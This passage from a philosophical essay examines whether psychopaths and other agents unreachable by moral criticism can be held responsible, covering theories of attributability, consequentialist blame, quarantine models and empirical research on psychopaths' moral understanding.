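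Ramirez compares the psychopath to an atheist in a religious community. The atheist knows that her neighbours think God forbids work on a certain day and understands from the outside how such reasons guide them, but she gives them no weight. If she works that day, it would be unfair of the neighbours to damn her, but Ramirez thinks they might appropriately show her contempt, which she can understand.

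The example may not help him. Many readers will think the neighbours' contempt is unjustified, because the atheist has done nothing wrong if there are no divine commands. To resemble the psychopath, she would have to be blind to reasons that exist. The neighbours might then have grounds for contempt, but the example would no longer show that contempt can be justified without the kind of reasons she is blind to.

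Ramirez's view also faces a difficulty about fairness. If resentment is unfair to psychopaths because it exposes them to harsh treatment for something they could not help, contempt and hatred seem no less harsh. Someone may resent a friend and still want an apology, whereas hatred often leads people to want the other person gone. Ramirez needs to explain why a psychopath's incapacity makes the milder attitude unfair but not the harsher ones. He can say that resentment, unlike contempt, presupposes an ability that psychopaths lack, but that argument is about whether the attitudes are accurate, and the original complaint was that resentment is unfair.

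Ramirez's position differs from Shoemaker's mainly in terminology. Both allow contempt for psychopaths and rule out resentment, but Shoemaker classifies contempt under attributability, while Ramirez calls it a form of accountability.

### Judging and grading

Shoemaker, Ramirez and Finlay all allow that other people can judge an unreachable agent to be cruel. Wolf's complaint about real-self theories suggests that this judgment may fall short of holding the agent responsible. We can call a knife blunt or a dog vicious without holding either responsible, and perhaps calling the thief callous is likewise only a negative evaluation of him.

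According to The Fourth Heaven, Watson's answer was that people's conduct does not merely result from their values, as a bad cut results from a blunt knife. In his view, people who act are pursuing ends they have adopted, and adopting an end means taking a stand that they must be ready to defend and answer for. This explains why judging a person differs from grading a knife, but it also brings attributability very close to answerability, and Shoemaker wanted to keep the two separate.

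Smith argues that attributability and answerability cannot be separated. Shoemaker's examples of attributability without answerability include a mother who cannot stop loving her serial killer son, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks it would be useless to ask her to justify her love, but that it still shows what she is like. Smith suspects that the years they spent together do give the mother reasons for her love, since she would probably not feel this way about a son she had given up at birth. Smith admits that neither side can prove its reading of such cases.

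Smith has a better argument from obsessive-compulsive disorder. Suppose Joe never visits his friend Bill in hospital after Bill's terrible accident, and someone calls Joe a coward. If the critic then learns that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder kept Joe at home, she will take it back. The disorder explains much of Joe's behaviour, so if explaining behaviour were enough for attributability, "coward" would still fit him. Smith concludes that people use words like "cowardly" and "cruel" only of people they regard as answerable.

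Other philosophers disagree about whether judgements that carry no demand are judgements of responsibility. *Competence, Attributability, and Blame* argues that attributability is not a kind of responsibility, and that psychopaths are not accountable either. Luvisotto argues in *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs* that attributability is a kind of responsibility and does not reduce to accountability.

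Smith's example supports less than she concludes from it. Learning about the disorder changes people's minds about Joe because it shows that he may care about Bill a great deal. The colleague learns nothing similar about the watched thief when she discovers that he cannot take in moral criticism. He still took her money because he wanted it and did not think her need for it mattered. So "callous" can still apply to him, although "coward" no longer applied to Joe. We also learn more about the thief from the word "callous" than we learn about a knife from its grade, because it describes what he treats as worth doing.

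The charge is still odd. Someone who calls a friend callous usually expects her to protest, explain herself or feel ashamed, and may withdraw the word if the explanation is good. The thief can dispute the facts or say that he was short of cash, but he cannot feel the force of the accusation. His colleagues may use the judgement to decide whether to trust him, and this use resembles grading.

He would probably still be answerable under Smith's test. Smith requires only that an act reflect the agent's evaluation of reasons, so that it makes sense to ask him to justify it, and his theft seems to reflect one. Shoemaker also requires that he could have seen the reasons against it. Smith and Shoemaker therefore mean different things by "answerable", and the choice between them is the same one that divided Talbert and Nelkin, who disagree about whether someone can slight a claim he was never able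 to see.

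## Blame justified by its effects, and the case for giving it up

Talbert and Nelkin disagree about what the watched thief's act meant when he took the money. Other philosophers focus on how blame can affect him afterwards. They think someone is responsible if praise and blame can improve how he behaves, so holding people to account is a way of managing them. Others go further and say that nobody deserves blame. They would instead use persuasion with people who can follow it and some humane kind of management with people who are dangerous.

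### Finding where a motive will work

Bennett stated the optimist's case using the theory that Moritz Schlick set out in *Problems of Ethics*, first published in German in 1930. Schlick belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who suspected that many traditional problems were confusions about words, and, as Bonicalzi explains in *Free Will* (2024), he thought free will was one of them. He cared more about responsibility, which he tied closely to punishment. He thought it barbaric to answer one pain with another for revenge. Punishment, in his view, should educate, by giving the offender a motive not to repeat the act and other people a motive not to copy it. For him, asking who is responsible meant asking where such a motive needs to be applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as denying that any "mysterious connection between transgression and requital" lies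 behind the question.

This theory handles several cases well. When a robber makes a cashier open a safe at gunpoint, we blame the robber because his conduct is what needs to change. We don't blame an offender's great-grandfather for passing on a vicious temperament, because nobody can work out how much he contributed and blame can't affect him anyway. Bennett noted that the theory also exempts people whom threats cannot influence.

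J. J. C. Smart defended a similar theory in 1961. He divided blame into "dispraise", a low grade like one given to a poor essay, and the ascription of responsibility. For Smart, calling someone responsible means only that he would have acted differently if given a motive to. His example is Tommy, a schoolboy who hasn't done his homework. If Tommy is not clever enough to do it, threatening him is silly. If he is lazy, a threat may work, so it makes sense to hold him responsible.

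Schlick and Smart would both hold the watched thief responsible whether or not he can understand his colleague's claim, because the camera stops him either way. They would not hold the treated thief responsible, since neither the speech nor the camera had any effect on him. Talbert agrees about the watched thief, but because of what the thief thinks of his colleague. Wallace and Darwall mainly distinguish people who can respond to a moral reason from people who respond only to a penalty, whereas Schlick and Smart distinguish people who respond to penalties from people whom only treatment will change. Schlick and Smart would therefore count an agent whom criticism cannot morally reach as fully responsible, provided that a penalty would deter him.

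### The dog and the chops

C. A. Campbell thought that Schlick's account could not capture what people mean by "responsible". In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?* (Campbell 1951), he describes a dog that runs off with the chops meant for its master's lunch. Punishing the dog may well improve its behaviour, but nobody ordinarily thinks it morally responsible. Schlick's account would also make infants responsible, along with any AI system whose behaviour changes in response to reward and penalty.

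Campbell says we excuse the dog because it couldn't help what it did, since its act was one link in an unbroken chain of causes. But many people who think human actions belong to such chains still distinguish a dog from a burglar. A simpler explanation is that the dog can learn that taking chops leads to trouble but cannot understand that they belong to someone else. If so, the example also counts against Schlick's verdict on the unreachable thief. The thief has learned what the camera leads to, but he understands his colleague's claim no better than the dog understands its master's. Schlick could limit responsibility to agents who can grasp a threat before anyone carries it out. This would exclude most animals but not the thief, and Schlick would need to explain why the ability to understand threats should matter so much.

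Campbell also objected that we hold people responsible long after their deaths, when punishment can't educate them, and that we make allowances for a bad upbringing, although someone who had one may be as easy to influence as anybody else. Bonicalzi thinks Schlick can answer objections like the one about the dead, because he only needs it to be possible in theory to identify the person in whom the causes of the act came together. Campbell had considered a similar reply and thought it gave up the point of the theory, which was to control future conduct.

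His most damaging example is a sincere but muddle-headed man who endangers the public by doing what he takes to be his duty, at great personal sacrifice. Most people would want to pressure him to stop, and many would also admire him a little. Schlick cannot describe this combination because he treats "Who is to blame?" and "Whom should we pressure?" as one question. Wallace objects to Smart on related grounds. The attitudes involved in blame respond to a particular person's past wrong, whereas someone who wants good results must consider everybody the response might influence. In exceptional cases, treating a person as blameworthy might even produce the best results when everyone in charge knows he is innocent.

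### Practices that teach people to notice

Manuel Vargas keeps the idea that effects justify blame, but he changes which effects count. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that a whole system of praise and blame is justified by how it supports our agency, helping us notice moral considerations and govern ourselves by them. He calls this the agency cultivation model. Under this model, a particular act of blame need not do any good, and an angry person need not be thinking about results.

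Vargas also holds that the system works through deterrence at first, and that most people gradually come to care about the behavior itself. For example, a child shares her toys to avoid a scolding, but after some years she cares about sharing and does it even when no adult is in the room.

This gives Vargas a better answer to Campbell's dog. The dog can be trained, but it cannot detect moral considerations, so it is not the kind of agent whose self-government the system supports. But Vargas sets a fairly low standard for detecting them. A person may respond to a moral consideration through a nagging feeling that she can't explain and doesn't recognise as moral. This is sensible, because many decent people could not explain their decency. But a thoroughly trained dog that leaves the chops alone in an empty kitchen may have a nagging feeling too. To exclude the dog, Vargas can say that the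 feeling must respond to the other person's interests and not merely to the chops. He would then have to exclude the unreachable thief too, because the thief's reluctance in front of the camera has nothing to do with his colleague.

It is less clear why a system justified by its effects should exempt such a man from blame. Denouncing him in public would teach him nothing, but it might teach children who were listening. Good effects on other people could therefore count in favour of blaming him. Vargas allows principles of justice to limit what the system may do to people, so he could say that it would be unjust to make an example of someone who cannot understand what he did wrong. But then the man's exemption would rest on a principle like Wallace's, and not on the benefits of blame.

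### Addressing a capacity that has yet to develop

In *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, McGeer bases her consequentialist reading of Strawson on the last paragraph of his lecture, where he says that we may have good reason to drop or modify some of our practices if we turn out to be wrong about their effects. McGeer infers that the ultimate rationale of these practices is to regulate behaviour. The passage supports a weaker claim, that bad effects can be a reason to abandon a practice even if good effects were not what justified it. A family might give up its Sunday lunches because they always end in a quarrel, although nobody ever held the lunches to prevent quarrels. But McGeer also defends the consequentialist position independently of her reading of Strawson.

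She compares blame with friendship. Friendships make the world better, but someone who helped her friends only after calculating the general benefit would not be much of a friend. Even a person who cares only about good consequences therefore has reason to think like a friend most of the time, and to reconsider only when she sees a warning sign. If a friend asks you to help him move to a new flat, you help, but if he asks you to help him move a body, you should reconsider. Similarly, resentment does the most good when people feel it sincerely and do not use it as a tool. The warning signs in this case are signs that someone is deluded or incapacitated, and people who see them should stop resenting him and consider how to manage him.

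McGeer thinks it matters how good behaviour is brought about. Someone who argues with you wants to change your mind, but that does not entitle him to do it with a hypnotic drug. Resentment likewise aims to improve conduct through moral exchange, and McGeer thinks this is the good that justifies blame. The medication that stopped the thief made the lockers safer, but it did not improve his conduct in this way.

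McGeer points out that even angry blame shows a person that others have not given up on him and think he can do better. He need not already understand what he did wrong, as long as he can be brought to see that other people are judging his conduct and that he owes them a response. He may at first be indignant at the accusation, but if the exchange continues, it may lead to an explanation, an apology and forgiveness, and he becomes better at such exchanges along the way. McGeer calls this "scaffolding" his moral capacities. Watson treated uptake as a condition of addressing someone properly, whereas McGeer thinks it is partly a result of having been addressed.

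This leads her to an unusual verdict on Robert Harris, the murderer whose childhood made Watson's readers ambivalent. She agrees that his history raises doubts about how far his moral capacities developed. But she thinks he is the sort of person others should hold responsible, because doing so might develop a moral capacity that has only begun to form in him. They might have to adapt their blame to his condition and partly adopt the objective stance.

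McGeer's argument gives people a reason to treat someone as responsible before he fully is, as parents do with a child, but it does not show that he was responsible for what he did earlier. Suppose that after years of reproach Harris had become able to take moral criticism. He could then have felt remorse for the murders, but gaining this ability later would not show that he had it when he committed them. Wallace could still think it unfair to sanction him for those acts, even if the sanctions had improved him.

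### When the capacity cannot be built

McGeer's justification does not cover an agent who would never develop the capacity, however long others addressed him. Others ought to manage him instead. Her theory therefore keeps the line between accountability and management, but draws it at whether someone could come to understand a moral demand rather than, as Watson did, at whether he can already understand it. Nobody can tell this from his current behavior alone. People may have to address him for a long time before they have good evidence that he never will, which is another reason for Bagnoli's warning against giving up too soon.

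The red lights may also fail. McGeer counts defensive indignation as a sign that someone is sensitive to norms, but an agent who is quick to resent and incapable of guilt would show plenty of it, perhaps only because he dislikes opposition. She admits that psychopathy may not set off the lights, since exempting psychopaths might strike most people as wrong, but she expects the norms about whom to exempt to change as people learn more about such conditions.

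Some evidence bears on whether the capacity can develop. Godman and Jefferson (2017), in *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, report that clinicians have long been pessimistic about treating psychopathy, but that results for children and adolescents are more encouraging. Harsh and inconsistent parenting is strongly associated with psychopathic traits. When programmes taught parents to show approval and disapproval clearly and consistently, children who scored high on a psychopathy checklist behaved somewhat better. Treating a child as a lost cause may reduce his chances of improving.

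These findings fit McGeer's theory but do not establish it. Children's characters are still forming, so the results are weak evidence about adults, and they mainly concern behaviour. A child who learns which acts bring disapproval may become like the persuaded thief, or like the watched thief, who behaves only when somebody can see him. Godman and Jefferson reply that even minor improvements in behaviour are worth having, and that ordinary approval and disapproval seldom require deep moral insight from anyone. That is fair, but it defends Schlick's kind of blame better than McGeer's.

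### Giving up desert for everyone

The American philosopher Derk Pereboom denies that anyone deserves blame in the basic sense, that is, deserves something unpleasant just for having knowingly done wrong. His best-known argument uses four versions of a case in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly. In the second, they programmed him that way early in his life. In the third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. In all four versions, Plum wants to kill White, thinks it over and acts on his own reasons. Pereboom holds that Plum does not deserve blame in the first version and that no difference between one version and the next could make him deserve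 it. He also holds that Plum would not deserve blame if his choice were partly a matter of chance, since he would not control the chance. McKenna has replied that if Plum really meets all the usual conditions for responsibility, he may be to blame even in the first version.

If Pereboom is right that no one deserves blame, unreachable agents are no different from anyone else in that respect. He would still keep some blaming practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the aims he thinks can justify them without desert: protecting potential victims, reconciling people with each other and with the moral community, and moral formation. In later work, he describes this kind of blame as a protest that aims at a better future.

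Only the first of these aims clearly applies to an agent who cannot take in moral criticism. He cannot be morally formed by reasons he doesn't grasp, and people find it hard to reconcile with someone who never acknowledges what he did. So the difference between people who can be reasoned with and people who can only be managed remains even if we give up desert. Pereboom thinks the persuaded thief and the unreachable thief deserve blame equally little, but he would have reason to talk to the first and only guard against the second.

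For dangerous people, Pereboom proposes a model based on quarantine, which Gregg Caruso has developed into a broader public health approach to crime. A state may isolate the carrier of a deadly infection, even if he caught it through no fault of his own, because other people have a right to protect themselves. It may confine a dangerous offender for the same reason. The comparison also implies that the state may not confine him more harshly or for longer than safety requires. Since he does not deserve to be confined, it owes him decent conditions and help in becoming safe to release. Caruso adds that the state should concentrate on the social causes of crime, such as poverty, just as public health authorities try to prevent epidemics so that fewer people need to be isolated.

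### The limits that desert provides

Russell notes in *Responsibility After 'Morality'* (2024) that theories that focus mainly on future effects and give little weight to desert encourage "treatment and control". Pereboom and Caruso intend their model to be humane, so the worry about it has to be more specific.

Herbert Morris's 1968 essay "Persons and Punishment" compares two ways of dealing with crime. In the first, rules protect everyone from violence and theft, and everyone carries the burden of obeying them. An offender takes the benefit without carrying the burden, and punishment removes this unfair advantage. In the second, people see every crime as a symptom of illness and respond with therapy. Morris thinks offenders would lose a great deal under the second approach, even though it sounds kinder.

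Someone who has served his sentence has settled his debt and can go home, but a patient stays until he is cured. A judge can give too long a sentence for a small theft, but a doctor who keeps the thief for years may be right that his condition is serious. If offenders were treated as patients, the authorities would have less reason to insist on a careful trial and no reason to wait for a crime, since it is better to treat an illness early. They might also change what a person is like against his will, whereas a penalty announced in advance leaves the decision to him. Morris concludes that people have a right to be punished instead of given treatment, which follows from a right to be treated as persons, whose choices help to determine what happens to them.

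This explains why the difference between deterrence and modification matters. A manager who points out the camera to the watched thief threatens him but leaves him the choice. Secretly putting the medication in his coffee would take that choice away. Morris's right depends on being able to choose, which the thief can do even if moral criticism means nothing to him. He also benefits from other people's restraint, because nobody takes his wages. On Morris's argument, an unreachable agent therefore has a claim to be punished for what he has done instead of treated for what he is, even if Wallace and Darwall are right that nobody should resent him.

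Pereboom and Caruso can meet some of these objections. On their model, the state could not confine a petty thief for years unless he was seriously dangerous, and would have to release him when the danger had passed. They could also demand strong evidence of danger and forbid treating people without their consent.

They would still disagree with Morris about a man who has finished his sentence and is as dangerous as ever. If desert limits what the state may do to him, it must let him go, but if only safety does, it may keep him and could have confined him before he committed any crime. Defenders of quarantine can reply that states already isolate infected people who have done nothing wrong. But a test can usually show whether someone is infected, whereas a prediction that he will attack somebody depends partly on choices he has not made yet. The disagreement is especially serious for an agent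 whom nobody can persuade or cure, because he may never be able to show he is safe.

### What an excuse would cost

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks the law should excuse people with severe psychopathy, because they lack conscience and empathy and do not see the point of morality. Courts do not currently accept psychopathy as removing criminal responsibility, as Godman and Jefferson explain. "Only fear of punishment", Morse writes, will give such a person a reason to respect other people's rights. He takes this to show that the person is outside the moral community and does not deserve blame, whereas Schlick would have taken that fear as proof that the person is responsible.

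Morse does not want to release dangerous people, so he considers civil commitment for people the courts excuse. Civil commitment means confining someone because he has a disorder and is dangerous, without convicting him of a crime, and reviewing his case periodically. Morse calls this "disease jurisprudence", as opposed to "desert jurisprudence", under which courts punish people for what they have done. He objects to using both on the same person, as some places do when they commit sex offenders after their prison terms.

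A review that Godman and Jefferson cite found that offenders with high scores on the standard psychopathy checklist were three times as likely as others to commit another crime, and four times as likely to commit another violent one. But these figures describe a group, some of whose members would never offend again. Morse doubts that anyone can predict who they are well enough to justify a general policy of detaining psychopaths.

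Commitment would also be hard to get out of. A prisoner's sentence usually ends, and he may get parole before then. A committed psychopath would have regular reviews, but he would probably fail them because no treatment is fully effective. Morse concedes that commitment would probably last indefinitely and be much worse than a punishment with the possibility of parole. He therefore expects psychopaths would not plead insanity even if the law allowed it. Sinnott-Armstrong's proposal to acquit psychopaths and confine them in secure facilities faces the same difficulty.

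A defendant who refuses the excuse for this reason is comparing two futures and choosing the one he prefers. Morris's right depends on this ability, which a person can have even if he cannot see anything wrong with what he did. Morse may therefore be right that a psychopath does not deserve resentment but wrong about which legal system should deal with him.

Punishment is not always the milder option. Godman and Jefferson report that courts often treat psychopathy as a reason for a harsher sentence, and that it has even been used to justify the death penalty instead of life imprisonment. These offenders are condemned as accountable and also punished more for being dangerous. Desert protects them only if it sets a maximum sentence that predictions of danger cannot raise. Godman and Jefferson would still treat most psychopaths as deserving punishment, but would let reliable predictions of danger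 affect the length of a sentence "within limits", which weakens that protection.

They argue for continuing to blame and punish psychopaths partly because doing so reaffirms moral norms for everyone else. They think this requires only that the offender has some understanding of the rules and the reasons for them. It is a weak reason for blaming someone who lacks even that understanding, since he would suffer for a lesson meant for others. The state could reaffirm the norm without blaming him, by declaring that the act was wrong and protecting the victim.

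Godman and Jefferson have a better argument about everyday life. A court can order a psychiatric report, but people who work with a liar or a bully rarely know whether he has psychopathic traits, how severe they are or whether he could change, so they recommend erring on the side of accountability. This is good advice if mistakes do little harm, but Godman and Jefferson acknowledge some evidence that angry condemnation makes people with personality disorders worse. They mention Hanna Pickard's recommendation that clinicians hold such patients responsible for their behaviour without rejecting them as people. A nurse who follows it tells a patient that he should not have hit someone, expects him to do better and imposes a consequence if he does it again, but she tries not to resent him.

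## What studies of psychopathy show about moral understanding

The psychopath in Talbert's and Nelkin's arguments is an idealised figure. Psychologists use the word for people who score high on a checklist, and no item on it measures whether moral criticism can reach them. Some of these people may be like the philosophers' psychopath and others may not. Since the 1990s psychologists have gathered relevant evidence, mostly by asking offenders and students what they think of various wrongs.

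### The checklist

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the diagnosis of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), where he described a lack of moral sense as one of its hallmarks. According to the Marshall Project (2025), he remained frustrated until his death in 1984 that other researchers doubted the idea or could not agree on a definition. In 1991, the psychologist Robert Hare published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which gave researchers a common measure.

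To measure psychopathy, an assessor reads a person's records, interviews him at length and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of twenty items. Some items concern personality, such as superficial charm, callousness and lack of remorse, and others concern an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle, such as juvenile delinquency and having no realistic long-term goals. Wonderly's *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* puts the cut-off at 30 points out of 40. Other researchers use 25 or 26. The average person scores about 4, and psychopaths make up less than one per cent of the population. Sinnott-Armstrong describes psychopathy as a continuum with a conventional threshold, so a man with 31 points need not differ in kind from a man with 29.

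Two people with the same score can also be very different. Fifteen items at 2 points each add up to the cut-off of 30, so someone could qualify with no points for lack of remorse or lack of empathy. Someone else could have full points for both and still fall far short because he holds down a job and has never been in trouble. The diagnosis therefore does not pick out the people who lack whatever moral understanding requires, even if some of those diagnosed do lack it.

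Researchers have even questioned whether people with high psychopathy scores lack empathy. A 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and his colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, found little evidence that they differ from other people on tests of empathy and emotion recognition. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) goes further and argues that the legal system has misused the diagnosis.

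The review is a problem for Shoemaker, whose verdict on psychopaths depends on their lacking empathy. It does not refute him, because assessors judge callousness from years of someone's life, and a short test may miss what they see in that record. But if a man gets points for callousness because he committed callous crimes, his score is not further evidence that he was incapable of acting better.

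### Hitting a waiter and wearing pyjamas

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention, using a task from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. Hitting people and pulling their hair are moral wrongs, while wearing pyjamas to school or drinking soup from the bowl only breaks a convention. Even four-year-olds will usually say that pyjamas are fine if the teacher allows them, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Someone who thinks hitting is wrong because it hurts should still think so when a teacher lifts the rule, unlike someone who thinks it is wrong only because a rule forbids it.

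Blair's subjects were patients in psychiatric hospitals with the legal classification "psychopathic disorder". According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they had trouble telling the two kinds of wrong apart. Blair's explanation is that most children find another child's distress unpleasant, so a child who hits someone and sees him cry is in effect punished, and learns not to hit. A child who is not bothered by crying would have to learn that hitting is wrong from what adults tell him, as he learns the rules about pyjamas.

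However, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser point out in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* that adult psychopaths judged most of the acts to be forbidden, whereas juvenile psychopaths judged most of them to be permissible. It is hard to see how one emotional deficit could produce both errors. A simpler explanation of the adults' answers is that patients who hope to leave hospital have good reason to condemn any act the researcher mentions, even one as harmless as wearing pyjamas.

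In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed this temptation by making 109 prisoners choose between the two categories, so that they could no longer look good by condemning everything equally. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did, and so did factors unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was too little data to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

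Their result undercuts Blair's, but it does not show that the prisoners saw a victim's pain as a reason. A man can sort acts correctly if he knows how other people sort them, as a foreigner can learn which French nouns are feminine. The task is also a doubtful measure of moral understanding. It relies on three marks of a moral rule: no authority can waive it, breaking it is serious, and people justify it by the welfare of victims. Levy notes that a rule often has some of these marks without the others. Pinching someone hurts, but it is less serious than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour, and boxers waive their right not to be punched.

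### From broken rules to reduced blame

Before the redesign, Levy had used findings like Blair's to argue that psychopaths are much less responsible than other offenders. He did so in a 2007 paper, "The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited". Matravers, in *Holding Psychopaths Responsible*, sets out the steps before replying to them:

1. Psychopaths think that harming others is wrong only because it is against the rules.
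2. Breaking a mere rule is usually much less wrong than committing a moral wrong, and deserves less blame.
3. So a psychopath who harms somebody is less responsible, and arguably much less, than an ordinary person who does comparable harm.

Levy also argued that psychopaths are not responsible for having become psychopaths.

Levy hoped to reach his conclusion without taking sides on what morality is. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant connect morality with practical reasoning, so they ask whether psychopaths have some intellectual incapacity. Followers of Hume connect it with emotion and ask whether psychopaths are capable of sympathy. Aristotelians think a proper grasp of morality requires both reasoning and emotion. Levy saw no hope of settling the question about psychopaths by first settling this larger and more controversial one. Matravers sympathises, but doubts that anyone can complete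 Levy's argument without returning to the question of what morality is.

He also thinks that Levy concludes too quickly from the experiments that psychopaths are less responsible. In his view, the distinction between moral and conventional rules may not matter much in itself. Moral rules generally cover more serious wrongs. Malicious wounding, for example, is more serious than rudeness to an aunt. If that is why the distinction seems important, a psychopath who knows that wounding is among the most serious offences knows much of what he needs to know, wherever he thinks the rule comes from.

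The conclusion also does not follow from the second step alone. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant deserves little blame because it does little harm. A man who wounds a waiter does far more harm, even if he thinks of it as the same sort of act. His belief reduces his blame only if blame depends on how wrong an agent takes his act to be. Talbert would deny that it does, so Levy needs a theory of blame that his opponents reject, and Matravers is right that the larger disputes come back.

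The evidence for the first step is poor. The adult psychopaths in the early studies condemned breaches of convention as firmly as they condemned violence, which is weak support for the claim that they regard all wrongs as merely conventional. Levy later wrote that we must give up the idea that the moral/conventional task tests for morality as such. His newer argument, about what psychopaths are able to intend, relies on other evidence.

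### Knowing and caring

In a 2010 study, Cima and colleagues instead gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 questions of the form "Would you do this?" about harming one person for some gain, usually to save several others. Seven actions were impersonal, such as flipping a switch to divert a runaway trolley, and fourteen were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Most people are more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. In a larger Dutch sample of 672 adults, people said yes to 75 per cent of the impersonal actions and 37 per cent of the personal ones.

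Patients with damage to a brain area important for social emotions are unusually willing to say they would push one person to his death to save several others. Cima and colleagues tested whether psychopaths are too, as they should be if emotion is what holds other people back. They compared psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy men. All three groups were more willing to do impersonal harms, such as flipping a switch that leads to a death, than personal ones such as pushing, and their answers did not differ significantly. The psychopaths also rated keeping promises and not stealing about as important as the others did. In a separate stress test, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the other men but not significantly in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong but do not care.

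The study supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second, because nobody measured caring. In four of the dilemmas where the harm would help others, psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often, but fourteen men are too few to show whether such a difference is real. Their average checklist score was 27, which is below the usual cut-off. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 8.6 for these scores, which is impossible if everybody scored at least 26.

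The wording of the questions also matters, because someone may be willing to do something he considers unacceptable. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students whether they would sacrifice one person to save several, and whether doing so was acceptable. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This is what one would expect of people who share other people's standards but feel less bound by them. It also makes the Dutch result harder to interpret, because Cima and colleagues asked only what the men would do and still found no difference.

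Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of moral dilemmas and moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants in total. People with higher psychopathy scores gave slightly more unusual answers. The correlation was .14, so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation. It was .18 in published studies and .03 in unpublished ones, so the true figure may be smaller. Marshall and colleagues repeat an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music", and conclude that they may understand morality better than most people suppose.

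Some of the choices behind that figure are open to question. On the dilemmas, favouring the sacrifice of one person to save several counted as a sign of moral deficit, although many philosophers would defend that answer. According to the paper's list of studies, only 344 of the participants had a score on any version of Hare's checklist. The others filled in questionnaires about themselves, and most were students or members of the public, few of whom can have been psychopaths in the clinical sense.

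Newer studies find larger differences in some respects. Someone who would push the man off the bridge may want to save the others, may not mind killing, or may just be quick to act. Psychologists use the CNI model to separate these possibilities by varying what is at stake and what the moral norm requires. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, which used this method with 443 people, those with more psychopathic traits conformed noticeably less to moral norms. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a similar study that asked some online workers what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Psychopathic traits were associated with unusual answers to both questions, which suggests a gap in knowledge as well as different personal standards. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of offenders, total PCL-R scores were unrelated to moral decisions, but scores for separate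 groups of traits were related to them.

Sinnott-Armstrong thinks any test of this kind has a basic flaw, because a practised liar can give the right answers. He and his collaborators therefore tested whether words such as "murder" set off an automatic negative response in prisoners in under a second, too fast to fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy had the response, but it was weak or absent in those high in psychopathy, who still responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not appreciate them.

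But he modelled the method on research into implicit bias, which finds that people who explicitly endorse equality can have automatic racial biases. Such people may still sincerely believe in equality. If so, a man without an automatic response to "murder" may still sincerely believe that murder is wrong. The missing response is better evidence that the belief does not move him than that he lacks it.

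Some psychopaths' remarks suggest that they lack moral understanding. Wonderly quotes a rapist with a high checklist score who knew that his victims were frightened but said he did not really understand it, because he had been scared himself and "it wasn't unpleasant". He knew the women were afraid without seeing why it mattered to them, which is the sort of deficit Finlay suspected. But the quotation comes from only one man, and lying is one of the traits that raise a person's checklist score.

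### Control, punishment and treatment

Psychopaths are also known for acting on impulse. Wonderly retells Hare's story of a man who realised on his way to a party that he had forgotten his wallet, and robbed a petrol station instead of walking home for it, badly injuring the attendant. Burghart, Schmidt and Mier (2024), in *Executive functions in psychopathy*, combined studies of the abilities to plan, hold back an impulse and switch between tasks. They found small deficits overall, and in planning and holding back impulses. But these deficits were associated with the impulsive and antisocial traits, while the interpersonal and emotional traits were associated with no deficit, and in some cases with better performance. So the callous, calculating psychopath philosophers have in mind probably has ordinary self-control.

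For deterrence to work, a person must also learn what bad consequences his actions will have for him. K. S. Blair (2006), a different researcher from James Blair, explains that theories which trace psychopathy to a lack of fear predict poor learning from punishment, but not necessarily from reward. Wonderly reports that psychopaths have trouble adjusting their behaviour after bad outcomes, and often lack the bodily reactions that normally accompany noticing the need to change. The philosopher Heidi Maibom counts this among several defects in their practical reasoning. Marko Jurjako and Luca Malatesti think that psychopaths can choose suitable means to their ends but sometimes miss the information they need to do so.

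People can learn about a penalty without trial and error, as a thief does when a manager tells him about the camera. Psychopaths know that theft and assault bring punishment, and Wonderly notes that they sometimes hold back to avoid it. Clear and certain penalties might therefore deter a psychopath whom vague or distant ones do not. Schlick held people responsible when a penalty could influence them. His view has the strange consequence that a psychopath who learned badly from punishment would be less responsible than one who learned well, even if both had equally little regard for their victims.

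Clinicians' pessimism about treating psychopaths may be exaggerated. The University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma* reports that Larsen has challenged Hare's ideas that psychiatric treatment cannot rehabilitate psychopaths and that it may make them worse. Berg, Smith and colleagues (2013) had already found that recent research did not support the view that psychopaths are untreatable. They traced the claim that therapy makes them worse mainly to one study with weak methods. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* reports that long, intensive treatment can reduce psychopathic behaviour, and can reduce reoffending for a considerable time. Sinnott-Armstrong sees similar promise in the psychologist Michael Caldwell's programmes, though he does not call them a cure.

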